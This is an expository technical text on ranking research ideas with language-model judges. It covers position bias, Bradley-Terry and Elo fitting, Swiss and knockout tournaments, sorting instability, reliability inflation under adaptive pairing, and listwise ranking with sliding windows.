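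Running both orders doubles the number of model calls, and *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) points out that the extra calls might be better used to compare new pairs. Correcting for order can also make little difference when a ranking draws on many comparisons. *LCES* (2025) used pairwise comparisons to score essays and measured agreement with human scores on a scale where 1 is perfect. The correction raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.649 to 0.653 on one set of essays and lowered it from 0.648 to 0.645 on another. The largest gain, from 0.510 to 0.536, was for Mistral-7B, a small model that often changed its choice when the order was swapped.

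To avoid a second call, *Will the Judge Flip?* trained a simple classifier to predict reversals from the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. The classifier did better than a baseline that didn't use the activations. A laboratory could use it to swap the order of ideas only in doubtful pairs, but would need access to the model's activations.

### Using one order per pair

Showing each pair once in random order takes half as many comparisons as showing it in both orders. Each verdict is still as biased as it would be with a fixed order, but the errors no longer all favour the same ideas, so they tend to average out over many pairs. They may not average out over only a few. An idea that appears in five pairs, for example, has a 1 in 16 chance of always being first or always being second. Assigning the positions so that each idea comes first about half the time avoids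 this.

A fixed order can ruin a test. The standard software for the RewardBench collection puts the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order to get a meaningful result.

Another option is to estimate b and subtract it. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) multiplies the odds of the first item by a constant, chosen so that both positions win equally often over a balanced set of comparisons. This is the same as adding a constant to the log-odds. For the judge with a b of 0.5, the multiplier would be e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

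Estimating the position bias b doesn't require showing any pair twice. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. Adding the three log-odds for the first idea leaves 3b, because each idea's strength is added once and subtracted once. Cai and colleagues identify which sets of comparisons allow this in general. They also tested their model, which has a separate b for each judge, with human preferences and five judges that are sensitive to order. When only 5% of the comparisons appeared in swapped order, a method that ignored position predicted the human choices much worse, while their model remained stable.

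The method fails if every idea is compared with only one reference idea and the reference always comes first, because b then can't be separated from the strength of the reference. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used this design with chatbot answers and warns that a position preference could have shifted all its win rates. If b is constant, it shifts every candidate's log-odds equally, so the design can still rank ideas, but it can't reliably show whether they are better than the reference.

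### Changing what the judge reads

The judge can also argue for each idea before it decides, or several models can debate the verdict. This could bring out merits that a quick reading would miss. But one idea still comes first in the prompt, and one side still argues first, so there is no reason to expect position bias to disappear. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described the effect of such set-ups on this and other biases as underexplored. A laboratory that uses a debate prompt should therefore run it in both orders too.

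Interleaving splits two texts into parts and alternates which text's part comes first. *PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used this to compare how well 12 models counselled simulated clients in conversations of 40–50 turns. It divided each conversation into stages and showed the judge, DeepSeek-R1, the first stage from model A, the first from model B, the second from B, the second from A, and so on.

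With whole conversations, the one shown first won 56.8% of comparisons and the one shown second won 37.5%. With interleaving, the figures were 47.4% and 46.0%. Interleaving thus made the individual verdicts much less biased, which should leave fewer reversals and so fewer ties, though the researchers still ran every match in both orders. Chen and colleagues conclude that swapping alone isn't enough, but these figures don't support that, because they count wins by position, which swapping isn't meant to change. Swapping gives each model both positions equally often, so that the advantage cancels in the models' totals.

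Interleaving needs texts with matching parts. Two full research proposals could be interleaved by presenting both problem sections, then both methods, then both sets of planned experiments, but one-sentence ideas like A to E can't be divided. Interleaving might also make it harder to judge whether each proposal is coherent as a whole, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

### Allowing or forbidding ties

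If the prompt forbids ties, a judge that finds no difference between two ideas must still pick one, and position bias may determine which. With only one order, that choice looks like a real preference. Swapping the order reverses a choice caused by position bias, and the laboratory can count the reversal as a tie.

Allowing ties leaves this decision to the judge, and the result depends on how readily it calls a tie. Suppose it answers "tie" whenever gap + b is between −0.4 and 0.4. In the example of X and Y, it picks X when X comes first (0.8) and calls a tie when Y comes first (0.2). If the range were −1 to 1, it would call a tie in both orders. Its answers would then be perfectly consistent but would no longer give any evidence that X is stronger.

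A judge may rarely call ties even when it is allowed to. In the counselling study, DeepSeek-R1 had that option but used it in under 5% of comparisons on most criteria.

Allowing ties also affects measured consistency. Shi and colleagues count a pair of judgments as inconsistent if the judge picks a winner in one order and a tie in the other, even though it never picked opposite ideas. They allowed ties on the software tasks but not on MT-Bench, so the consistency figures for the two sets aren't directly comparable.

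Forbidding ties is simpler if a laboratory judges each pair in both orders, because swapping the order already reveals which pairs are close. If each pair is judged in only one order, a tie option lets the judge report that it can't tell which idea is better.

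## Turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking

A ranking built from pairwise verdicts depends on the method used to combine them and on which pairs the judge compared.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each idea i a strength s(i) and sets

P(i beats j) = σ(s(i) − s(j))

This is the model of position bias from the previous section with b set to zero. Only differences between strengths matter, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing.

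Suppose a judge compares ideas A, B and C from the example pool ten times per pair, five times in each order. A beats B seven times, B beats C seven times, and A beats C eight times. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood chooses the strengths s that make these verdicts most probable, by maximising the sum of ln σ(s(winner) − s(loser)) over all thirty verdicts. At the maximum, each idea's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

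That condition is enough to solve the example by hand. A has 15 wins, B has 10 and C has 5. B is in the middle, so the gap between A and B must equal the gap between B and C. If we call that gap d, A's predicted wins are 10σ(d) + 10σ(2d). This must equal 15, which gives d = 0.756.

| Pair | Wins out of ten | Fitted gap | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
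| B over C | 7 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| A over C | 8 | 1.51 | 0.82 |

The predictions don't match the results exactly, because the model fits three results with only two gaps. Taken alone, a 7–3 record implies a gap of 0.85. Two such gaps would give A an 84% chance against C, but A won only 80% of those comparisons, so the fitted gaps are slightly smaller.

Many papers report strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of strength is 400/ln(10), or about 174 points. Each gap of 0.756 is 131 points.

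The estimates are still rough after thirty comparisons among three ideas. The gap between A and B has a standard error of about 0.57, so these verdicts aren't enough to establish that A is better than B. The gap between A and C is about 2.4 times its standard error, which is fairly good evidence that A is better than C. These standard errors assume that the thirty verdicts are independent, so they don't account for any error that the judge repeats every time.

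The model also can't represent a cycle. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by 7–3, every idea would have ten wins, so the model would give all three the same strength and predict 50% for every pair. The ranking alone doesn't reveal this misfit, so a team should compare the predictions with the actual results.

The fit is an ordinary logistic regression. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it in *SciArena* to rank 47 models from more than 20,000 votes by researchers on answers to scientific questions. Each vote becomes a row of numbers, with 1 for the model shown first, −1 for the model shown second and 0 for all the others. Adding a constant term would also estimate the position bias b. The basic regression doesn't allow ties, so Zhao and colleagues enter every vote twice and count a tie as one win for each side. A pair of ideas whose verdict changes when their order is swapped needs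 no special treatment, because the two verdicts already give each idea one win.

In small pools, an idea often wins every comparison. Its strength then has no finite estimate, because a higher strength always makes its record more probable. Software usually solves this by pulling all strengths slightly towards the average.

### Win rates and Elo updates

Counting wins is simpler than fitting a Bradley-Terry model and gives the same order in a complete round robin. The two orders can differ when ideas have faced different opponents. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) ranked nine language models by the jokes they wrote in response to news headlines. Llama 3.3 70B won 21.8% of its matches when every model played every other, but 42.3% when the schedule favoured opponents of similar standing. Ranking by win rate would have moved it from eighth place to sixth, but the Bradley-Terry ranking,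 which adjusts for Llama's weaker opponents, kept it eighth.

Elo ratings can also be computed one match at a time. The winner gains K × (1 − E) points, where E is its chance of winning based on the ratings before the match, and the loser loses the same number. K controls how fast ratings change and is often 32.

The result then depends on the order of the matches. Suppose A and B start level and A wins seven of their ten comparisons. A finishes 43 points ahead if all its wins come first, but 127 points ahead if all its losses come first, because later verdicts count for more. That makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes over time, but the text of an idea doesn't change between comparisons.

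Ajayi and Mitra measured this effect by replaying all their matches in ten random orders. A model's final rating had a standard deviation of about 30 points across the orders. They consider this small because the models' ratings span more than 200 points, but neighbouring models are often much closer together. On their second set of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 14 points ahead of GPT OSS 120B under the Bradley-Terry model, but 8 points behind it when Elo ratings were averaged over the ten orders.

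Some systems that generate ideas, such as Google's AI co-scientist, rank them with Elo ratings. Updating a rating takes less computation than refitting the whole model, but refitting it for fifty ideas takes a fraction of a second, so the saving is negligible compared with the computation needed for the judge's verdicts.

### Which pairs to compare

The schedule determines most of the cost. The figures for 50 ideas assume one presentation order per pair.

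| Schedule | Comparisons for N ideas | For 50 ideas | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 1,225 | A full order, with a check on every pair |
| Swiss tournament | About N/2 per round | 150 in six rounds | An approximate full order |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 49 | A single winner |
| Sorting | On the order of N log₂ N | About 280 | A full order, if the judge rarely contradicts itself |

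A round robin has the most redundancy. Each idea has 49 results, so one wrong verdict has little effect on its place. The judge can also make all the comparisons at once, whereas in the other schedules the next pairs depend on earlier verdicts.

A Swiss tournament pairs ideas at random in the first round and in later rounds matches ideas with similar records, avoiding rematches. Every idea stays in until the end. Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues (2026) used this method in *SABER-MATH* to rate how relevant 150 candidate problems were to a given mathematics problem. Twenty rounds took 1,500 comparisons, whereas a round robin would have taken 11,175. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts.

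A Swiss tournament needs fewer comparisons than a round robin because it pairs ideas of similar strength, and close comparisons carry more information. If one idea beats another with probability p, a verdict contributes p(1 − p) units of statistical information about the gap between them. An even match contributes 0.25 units, while a match that one side wins 90% of the time contributes 0.09, about a third as much. But close pairs are also the most exposed to position bias, so balancing the presentation order matters more in a Swiss tournament than in a round robin.

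A knockout tournament eliminates the loser of each match. In *Knockout LLM Assessment*, Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) pair the candidates at random in each round and let one advance without a match if the number is odd. This method needs few comparisons, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best idea. The best of 64 ideas has to win six matches in a row. If it has an 80% chance of winning each match, it wins the tournament only 26% of the time, and if it has a 95% chance, it wins 74% of the time.

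A knockout also doesn't reliably identify the second-best idea, which may meet the best one in the first round and be eliminated. If the verdicts are consistent, the second-best idea must be one of those that lost directly to the winner. With 64 ideas there are six of these, so five more comparisons are enough to find it.

Sandan and colleagues used their knockout to produce scores as well as a winner. In every match the judge scored both answers, and each answer's final score was its average over all its matches. When the judge saw each pair in both orders, the average correlation with human scores on exam answers and translations rose from 0.405 with pointwise scoring to 0.475 with the knockout. With the largest judge, Llama 3.1 70B, however, the correlation on translations fell from 0.397 to 0.268. Most of the comparisons favour the knockout, but they test side-by-side scoring more than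 the elimination of losers.

A laboratory that needs only the top few ideas can stop a sorting algorithm early. One pass of bubblesort compares neighbours from the bottom of the list to the top and moves the winner up each time, so the best idea ends in first place. Three passes find the top three of 50 ideas with 144 comparisons, provided the verdicts are consistent.

### Why sorting is fragile

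Sorting algorithms save comparisons by inferring some verdicts from others. If D beats B and B beats A, the algorithm places D above A without comparing them. This inference is always correct for numbers, but a judge may prefer A to D.

Take that cycle, in which D beats B, B beats A and A beats D, and an algorithm that adds each new idea at the bottom of the list and moves it up for as long as it wins:

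| Starting order | Comparisons made | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| D, B, A | D beats B, B beats A | D, B, A |
| B, A, D | B beats A, A beats D | B, A, D |
| A, D, B | A beats D, D beats B | A, D, B |

The judge gives the same verdicts every time, yet any of the three ideas can finish first. In each case the algorithm stops after two comparisons, so its output doesn't show the cycle. A round robin would include the third comparison, and each idea would have one win.

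Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-RankFusion*, measured how much the starting order matters with real judges. For each search query they had a judge sort 100 passages by relevance, starting either from the order given by BM25, a standard keyword-search method, or from the reverse of that order. They compared bubblesort with heapsort, which arranges the items in a tree and needs far fewer comparisons. The table shows the quality of the top ten as NDCG@10, where 1 is perfect:

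| Judge | Bubblesort, BM25 order | Bubblesort, reversed | Heapsort, BM25 order | Heapsort, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.720 | 0.677 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.724 | 0.650 | 0.737 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.654 | 0.415 | 0.685 | 0.659 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.651 | 0.399 | 0.691 | 0.660 |

Bubblesort suffered much more because it moves a passage up one place at a time. A relevant passage at the bottom has to win dozens of comparisons in a row to reach the top ten, and a single contrary verdict can stop it. Bubblesort also needed more comparisons, about 3,574 per query against 973 for heapsort. Comparing every pair once would have taken 4,950.

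Zeng and colleagues attribute the instability to verdicts that can't be put in order, but position bias probably also contributed. They counted a pair as tied if swapping the two passages in the prompt changed the judge's verdict, and a tie leaves both passages where they are in the ranking. So a judge with many such ties preserves part of the starting order even if its verdicts never form a cycle.

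Reversing the list tests only one starting order, which is especially bad for bubblesort. Zeng and colleagues also tried ten random starting orders with six judges. The variance of Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings was about two and a half times as high with bubblesort as with heapsort, but heapsort's rankings varied too. Averaging each item's position across the six judges' rankings, a method called the Borda count, made the results more stable than any single judge's with heapsort, but not with bubblesort.

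These judges are from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest of them lost the least. Current models that seldom change their verdicts when the two ideas swap places should sort more reliably. One wrong verdict can still misplace an idea, because the algorithm has few other results to correct it with. Anyone who sorts ideas should at least shuffle the list and sort it again.

### A complete Swiss tournament

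*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei et al., 2026) uses Swiss tournaments to select research ideas. Its benchmark gives language models the references of a published paper, but not the paper itself, and tests whether they can work out the paper's main idea. Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3) each propose five hypotheses. The other models review each hypothesis, and the model that proposed it may revise it. The models' first hypotheses then compete in one tournament, their second hypotheses in another, and so on, producing five winners per paper.

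Each tournament has four hypotheses and three rounds. The software pairs the hypotheses at random in the first round and by current score after that, avoiding rematches where possible. A match works as follows:

1. The two models that proposed the competing hypotheses recuse themselves, which leaves the other two as judges.
2. Each judge compares the hypotheses twice, once in each order, and must pick a winner each time. It sees only the anonymised references and has instructions to choose the hypothesis that better fits the idea they imply.
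3. The match therefore has four ballots, and each is worth half a point. A 4–0 vote gives 2 points to 0, a 3–1 vote gives 1.5 to 0.5, and a 2–2 vote gives each side 1.
4. After three rounds, the hypothesis with the most points wins.

A 2–2 vote happens when both judges change their verdicts after the swap, or when each judge is consistent but they disagree with each other. Both cases give the same points, but the software logs every judge that contradicts itself, so the researchers can tell position bias from real disagreement.

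Recusal stops models from voting for their own work, but it also means different judges decide different matches. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 judge Claude's hypothesis against GPT's, while Claude and GPT judge Kimi's against GLM's. If the judges' preferences differ, a hypothesis's total depends partly on which models judged it.

With only four entrants, the Swiss format saves no ballots over a round robin, because its three rounds of two matches cover all six possible pairs in a different order. Either format takes 24 ballots per tournament and 120 per paper. The Swiss format does save ballots in larger pools. Under the same rules, fifty ideas would need 600 ballots for six Swiss rounds, compared with 4,900 for a round robin.

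Across 643 papers in six fields, language models judged that an average of 36.0% of the winning hypotheses matched the paper's real idea, compared with 14.5% for the best single model working alone. The tournament may not explain the whole difference, because the process also let models revise their hypotheses, and the final versions were about twice as long.

Chen and colleagues calculated what selection alone could have achieved. Choosing at random from the four unrevised hypotheses would give a match rate of about 12.6%. Always choosing the best of the four, which would require knowing the answer, would give 30.8%. The full process reached 35.6% when all papers counted equally, so better selection from the unrevised hypotheses can't explain the whole gain. We can't tell how much the tournament contributed without a test that picks revised hypotheses at random.

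### Adaptive pairing followed by one fit

Scores within a Swiss tournament have the same weakness as win rates, since ideas with equal scores may have faced opponents of different strength. Ajayi and Mitra therefore use temporary scores only to choose pairs, and compute the final ranking separately. In each round, their software takes the highest-scoring model without an opponent and pairs it with the model it has met least often among those with similar scores. It repeats this until every model that can be paired has an opponent, then collects the verdicts and updates the temporary scores. When the budget runs out, it discards those scores and produces the final ranking by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the matches at once.

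They tested this on 300 news headlines and on a more varied set of 400 prompts. A full round robin among nine models takes 36 comparisons per prompt, and they also tried 12 and 8. The models in first place and the last two places stayed the same, but the order in the middle changed. On the headlines, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, GPT OSS 120B rose from sixth place to fourth with 12 comparisons and to third with 8.

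The published results also make it possible to check whether the Bradley-Terry fit was better than counting wins. The table shows how many of the 36 pairs of models each method put in the opposite order to the full round robin, again with the Llama judge:

| Comparisons per prompt | Prompts | Pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry | Pairs reversed, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Headlines | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | Varied | 3 | 2 |
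| 8 | Headlines | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | Varied | 5 | 3 |

The Bradley-Terry fit did no better than simple win rates in any of these cases, although it is the sounder method when models face different opponents. It corrected the place of Llama 3.3 70B but moved other models too far. Sampling error probably doesn't explain this. With 8 comparisons per prompt on the headlines, GPT OSS 120B was rated 1122, with a 95% confidence interval of 1057 to 1208. Its rating in the full round robin was 1015, well below that range. Perhaps the gaps between models don't add up as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so results against a few frequent opponents don't reliably predict results against the rest.

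Comparing ideas yields less data than comparing models. A judge can compare nine joke-writing models hundreds of times on different prompts, but each idea is a single text, so repeating a comparison between two ideas mostly measures the judge's randomness. A laboratory that can run only a few rounds should therefore trust the top and bottom of the ranking more than the middle.

### How adaptive pairing can inflate reliability

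Education researchers faced a related problem years earlier. In comparative judgement, examiners decide which of two essays is better instead of marking each one, and a statistical model turns their decisions into a scale. Adaptive comparative judgement pairs essays with similar current scores, much like a Swiss tournament. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports that 23 teachers and examiners ranked 564 geography essays this way with a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean no random error.

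Such figures usually come from a formula that compares the spread of the estimated strengths with their standard errors:

reliability = (variance of the estimates − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimates

If the judges choose at random among equally good essays, the true reliability is zero, but adaptive pairing can make the estimated reliability much higher.

Suppose 40 equally good ideas enter a Swiss tournament and the judge decides every match by coin toss. After the first round, the 20 winners have a 20–0 record against the 20 losers. The second round pairs winners with winners and losers with losers, so that record doesn't change. The only evidence of a gap between the two groups is still the coin tosses that created them.

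With random pairing, about ten of the second-round matches would pit a first-round winner against a first-round loser. The coin would split these about evenly, bringing the winners' record against the losers to roughly 25–5. The apparent gap would shrink then and in later rounds. Adaptive pairing postpones most of these corrective matches, so lucky ideas keep their lead for longer and the estimates spread too far apart.

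The standard errors make this worse. Comparisons give the most information when the two ideas have similar estimated strengths. An adaptive tournament favors such pairs, so its standard errors are small, and the formula subtracts too little from a variance that is already too large.

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, a later paper on the method, credits a 2015 report by Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment with identifying the problem. The paper attributes the problem to the adaptive part of the algorithm and says it arises under certain conditions. The essays in Whitehouse and Pollitt's study surely differed in quality, so some of the 0.97 reflected real differences, but we can't tell how much from the coefficient.

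A second judge doesn't solve the problem if it compares the same selection of pairs, because the two judges can agree more closely while both rankings move away from the full round-robin results. On the varied prompts in *HumorRank*, two judges' rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.889 in the full round robin and were identical with 8 comparisons per prompt. But the identical rankings placed the model HumorGen-7B sixth, while the full round robins had placed it third with one judge and fourth with the other.

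A sound check needs evidence from outside the adaptive run. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes a study in which Bramley and Sylvia Vitello had one set of examiners judge 150 exam essays in adaptive pairs and another set judge the same essays in random pairs. Correlating the two sets of scores avoids relying on a coefficient calculated within the adaptive run.

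A laboratory can do a similar test with a language model by running the whole tournament twice, with different random pairings, and correlating the two rankings. If the judge picked winners at random, the correlation would be zero on average. An alternative that needs fewer comparisons is to leave some random pairs out of the fit and see how often the fitted strengths predict their verdicts. Both tests measure only whether the ranking is repeatable, not whether it is right.

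## Ranking a group of ideas in one prompt

Comparing every pair among ideas A to E takes ten prompts, whereas a single group prompt can cover all ten pairs. How much it settles depends on the output it asks for:

| Output | Example for A to E | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Full ordering | D, B, A, C, E | All ten pairs |
| Best of the group | D | The four pairs that include D |
| A score for each idea | A 6, B 7, C 6, D 8, E 2 | Nine pairs (A and C tie), plus the level of each idea |

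A language model judge can be given a group of ideas in one prompt and asked to order them all, pick the best one, or score each one. Papers usually call these methods listwise ranking, setwise ranking and batched pointwise scoring, respectively. Setwise ranking leaves the other ideas unranked, so a full order takes more prompts. In batched pointwise scoring, the judge reads the ideas together but scores each one, so a team can still set a minimum score and reject the whole pool if no idea reaches it.

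### What seeing the group adds

In a group prompt, the judge reads B and D together and can apply the same standard to both. It can also detect duplicates. *ResLPO* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from product reviews. When the judge sees each review alone, five strong reviews can all get the same high score, while a sixth gets no credit for offering a different perspective. Scoring ideas one at a time could likewise fill a shortlist of five with versions of idea A.

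The measured gains are small. Jiang and colleagues built a system that scores each review alone, then adjusts the scores using a small network that takes the whole group as input. This raised ranking quality (NDCG, where 1 is perfect) from 0.918 to 0.931 for groups of ten and from 0.801 to 0.809 for groups of fifty. The reference scores came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was prompted to rate a single review at a time, so a system couldn't do better on the test by spotting duplicates.

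Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, trained a judge to score texts in groups and then had it score them one at a time. Scoring the texts together raised NDCG@10 by 0.043 when the task was to find the two passages out of ten that jointly answer a question. Group scoring made no measurable difference when each passage only had to match a search query, and the results for chatbot answers were mixed. Group prompts may help most when the value of one text depends on the others.

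### How a third idea can reverse two others

The other ideas in the prompt can also distort the judge's choice. Suppose a judge asked for the best idea picks D 55% of the time and B 45%. If someone adds a reworded copy of D and the two versions split D's share evenly, each wins 27.5% of the time, and B becomes the most frequent winner although neither B nor D has changed.

This is a choice-set effect. Another is the decoy effect, which *Instructed to Bias* (2023) tested on language models. A decoy is an added option that is worse than one of the two original options in every respect, but not worse than the other in every respect. Adding it can shift people's choices towards the option that clearly beats it, a shift that no fixed ranking of the options can produce.

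Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured choice-set effects in almost 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. In the main tasks, Jev had to identify what a customer's message was asking for. When the researchers added a paraphrase of the leading wrong answer, the correct answer's probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640. Most of the paraphrase's probability came from the original wrong answer, as in the example of the two copies of D.

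Adding an unrelated option shifted the log-odds between the two leading answers, typically by 0.20 to 0.23, even when that option received at most 0.1% of the probability. The shift grew with the length of the list and reached about 1 with 255 options, enough to turn an even choice into 73% against 27%.

Jev is a classifier, so these figures don't transfer directly to a judge of ideas. For comparison, Rajput and colleagues tested a small general model that read all the options in its prompt, which is a closer match. One added option typically shifted its log-odds by 0.7 to 1.1. An added option barely affected a model that scored every option separately, but separate scoring can reduce accuracy. When the researchers asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option, the choice-set effect almost vanished, but Jev picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

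Batched scoring has the same weakness. *Judged in Company* (2026) cites a study in which 1–27% of screening decisions changed when the model processed items in batches of 20 instead of one at a time. The changes didn't always show up in average accuracy.

### Skipped and repeated ideas

A judge that writes out a long ranking can omit ideas or list them twice. *長文脈LLMによるゼロショット文書ランキングにおけるランキング手法とモデル規模が有効性・効率性に与える影響* (沖本, 中野 and 官上, 2026), a study from the Japanese internet company LINE Yahoo, tested 11 models on ranking 100 search results. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B listed most of the first 49 results in nearly reverse numerical order and then repeated result 1 over and over. Jiang and colleagues' baseline ranking model couldn't reliably produce a complete ranking of 50 reviews.

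When a model repeats or omits items in its ranking, software usually ignores the repeats and adds the missing items at the end in their original order. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* that this repair can make position bias worse because it preserves part of the input order. A laboratory ranking ideas can instead count the labels in each answer and rerun the prompt if any are missing.

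### Two limits on length

A model's judgement can degrade long before a prompt fills its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) had three models score up to 90 passages in one prompt. The longest prompt held about 24,000 words, well within every model's window, but towards the end of a batch of 90, the models gave relevant and irrelevant passages nearly the same scores. With 30 passages per prompt, the models could tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones throughout the batch.

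These models were from 2024, as was Qwen2.5-7B, which 沖本 and colleagues tested with different numbers of passages. When it produced a full ordering, its NDCG@10 fell from 0.604 with 20 passages to 0.464 with 100. When it scored the passages together, NDCG@10 fell only from 0.612 to 0.569. Scoring may be easier because the model can take each passage in turn, while a full ordering requires it to keep track of them all.

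### Sliding windows

The usual way to rank a list that is too long for one prompt is to rank overlapping parts of it, starting from the bottom. *ReasonRank* (2025) describes the standard setting, in which a window of 20 items moves up a list of 100 in steps of 10, so one pass takes nine calls.

| Call | Positions ranked | Positions that the next call includes again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81–100 | 81–90 |
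| 2 | 71–90 | 71–80 |
| 3 | 61–80 | 61–70 |
| … | … | … |
| 8 | 11–30 | 11–20 |
| 9 | 1–20 | – |

After each call, the top ten ideas in the window move on to the next window and the other ten stay where they are. If the judge's rankings never contradict each other, one pass moves the ten best ideas from wherever they started to the top, in the right order, because each of them always finishes in the top half of its window.

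The eleventh-best idea has no such guarantee. If the eleven best ideas all start in the bottom 20, the first call puts the eleventh at position 91, and no later window includes it. Weak ideas can also stay near the top, because ideas that start in positions 1 to 10 appear only in the last call. Even the worst idea in the pool finishes 20th or higher if it starts there.

Mistakes by the judge mainly hurt good ideas that start low. An idea at position 95 has to finish in the top half of eight windows in a row to reach the last one. If the judge places it correctly 95% of the time in each window, and its errors are independent, the idea reaches the last window only 66% of the time.

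More passes can sort the rest of the list. A full sort takes ten passes, or 90 calls, by the formula in *RankLLM* (2025). Skipping the places that earlier passes have settled reduces the total to 45 calls. Bubblesort is the same method with a window of two and a step of one.

### One long prompt or nine windows

Many current models can read 100 short texts at once, which would make windows unnecessary. 沖本 and colleagues compared the two approaches, along with batched scoring, on the top 100 keyword-search results for each query. They shuffled the passages every time and turned off the models' reasoning. The table shows NDCG@10 for six of the 11 models:

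| Judge | Sliding windows | Full ordering in one prompt | Batched scoring in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.464 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.672 | 0.512 | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.704 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.734 | 0.701 | 0.665 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.736 | 0.707 | 0.722 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.750 | 0.749 | 0.717 |

Windows gave the best results for all 11 models. Using one prompt instead made the results much worse for the small open models but barely changed them for Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the group. One prompt was faster for all five commercial models. Gemini 3 Flash took 5.5 seconds per query with one prompt and 28.8 seconds with windows, which have to run one after another. But one prompt was slower for five of the six open models. Qwen3-8B took 342 seconds per query with one prompt and 91 seconds with windows. The researchers suggest that faulty output,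 such as repeated labels, may have added to the time.

The number of passages in each prompt can also affect the best way to get a ranking from the model. *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026) ranked passages by how much attention a model's internal layers gave to each one. With all 100 passages in one prompt, this worked better than using the ranking the model wrote out (0.457 against 0.428), but with windows of 20 it lost that advantage. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

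### Position bias in lists

A laboratory comparing two ideas can run both orders and estimate the position bias, but ten ideas have 3,628,800 possible orders, too many to run. Running the list forwards and backwards shows each pair in both orders, but ideas in the middle stay there. Ten rotations, each moving the first idea to the end, put every idea in every position once, but each idea nearly always follows the same neighbour. Random shuffles vary both positions and neighbours, though they cover only a small sample of the possible orders.

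The bias doesn't always favour the start of the list. Qiao and colleagues found that ranking models were less likely to move a passage to the top if it came late in the input, but Korikov and colleagues found that GPT-4o had trouble with passages in the middle of batches of 90. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B favoured later items when it ranked films.

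Bito and colleagues had three small models from 2024 rank films and books for individual users, in lists of 15, 25 and 50 items. They gave each model every list in 20 random orders. They read the rankings from token probabilities, so an identical prompt always gave the same ranking and any difference came from the order of the items. With 25 items, the average Kendall's tau between the rankings from two orders was 0.58 to 0.70, depending on the model and dataset, which means that reordering the list reversed 15–21% of the pairs on average.

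They then tested three remedies. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B with lists of 25 films. The hit rate is the share of lists whose top five included a film the user later chose.

| Method | Runs per list | Tau between orders | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 1 | 0.64 | 0.556 |
| Combine the rankings from three shuffles | 3 | 0.75 | 0.548 |
| Pick the best item, remove it, reshuffle and repeat | 25 | 0.83 | 0.563 |
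| STELLA | Up to 10, after calibration | 0.12 | 0.592 |

STELLA estimates a model's position bias from lists in which the right answer is known, then uses that estimate to correct new rankings. It had the highest hit rate for every model and dataset, but when the same items were given in different orders, its rankings had almost nothing in common. Items from every position in the input had a nearly equal chance of reaching the top five, but this doesn't show that the rankings were consistent, because random rankings would give the same result.

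The study's second measure is how much the preference between two items changes as their positions vary. It ranks the methods in the same order as the first, but its absolute values are less reliable because they rest on few observations. If each list is divided into a beginning, a middle and an end, two items have nine combinations of positions, and 20 shuffles provide only about two observations of each.

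Repeating an identical prompt doesn't reveal position bias. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026) put 100 candidates in one prompt and got consistent scores across repeated runs, but changing the order of the candidates could still affect ranking quality.

### Equal quality, different winners

Suppose again that tests of the five ideas give the order A, D, B, E, C. A judge sees the ideas in one order and ranks them D, A, B, E, C. When it sees them in another order, it ranks them A, B, D, E, C. Each ranking has one pair wrong, so both have a Kendall's tau of 0.8 and a Spearman correlation of 0.9. But a laboratory that could fund only one experiment would test D in the first case and A in the second.

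Averaging over many pools hides even more of the effect of order. One order can produce a good ranking for one pool and a bad one for another, while a second order does the reverse. Both orders can then have the same average quality, even though the better order differs between the pools.

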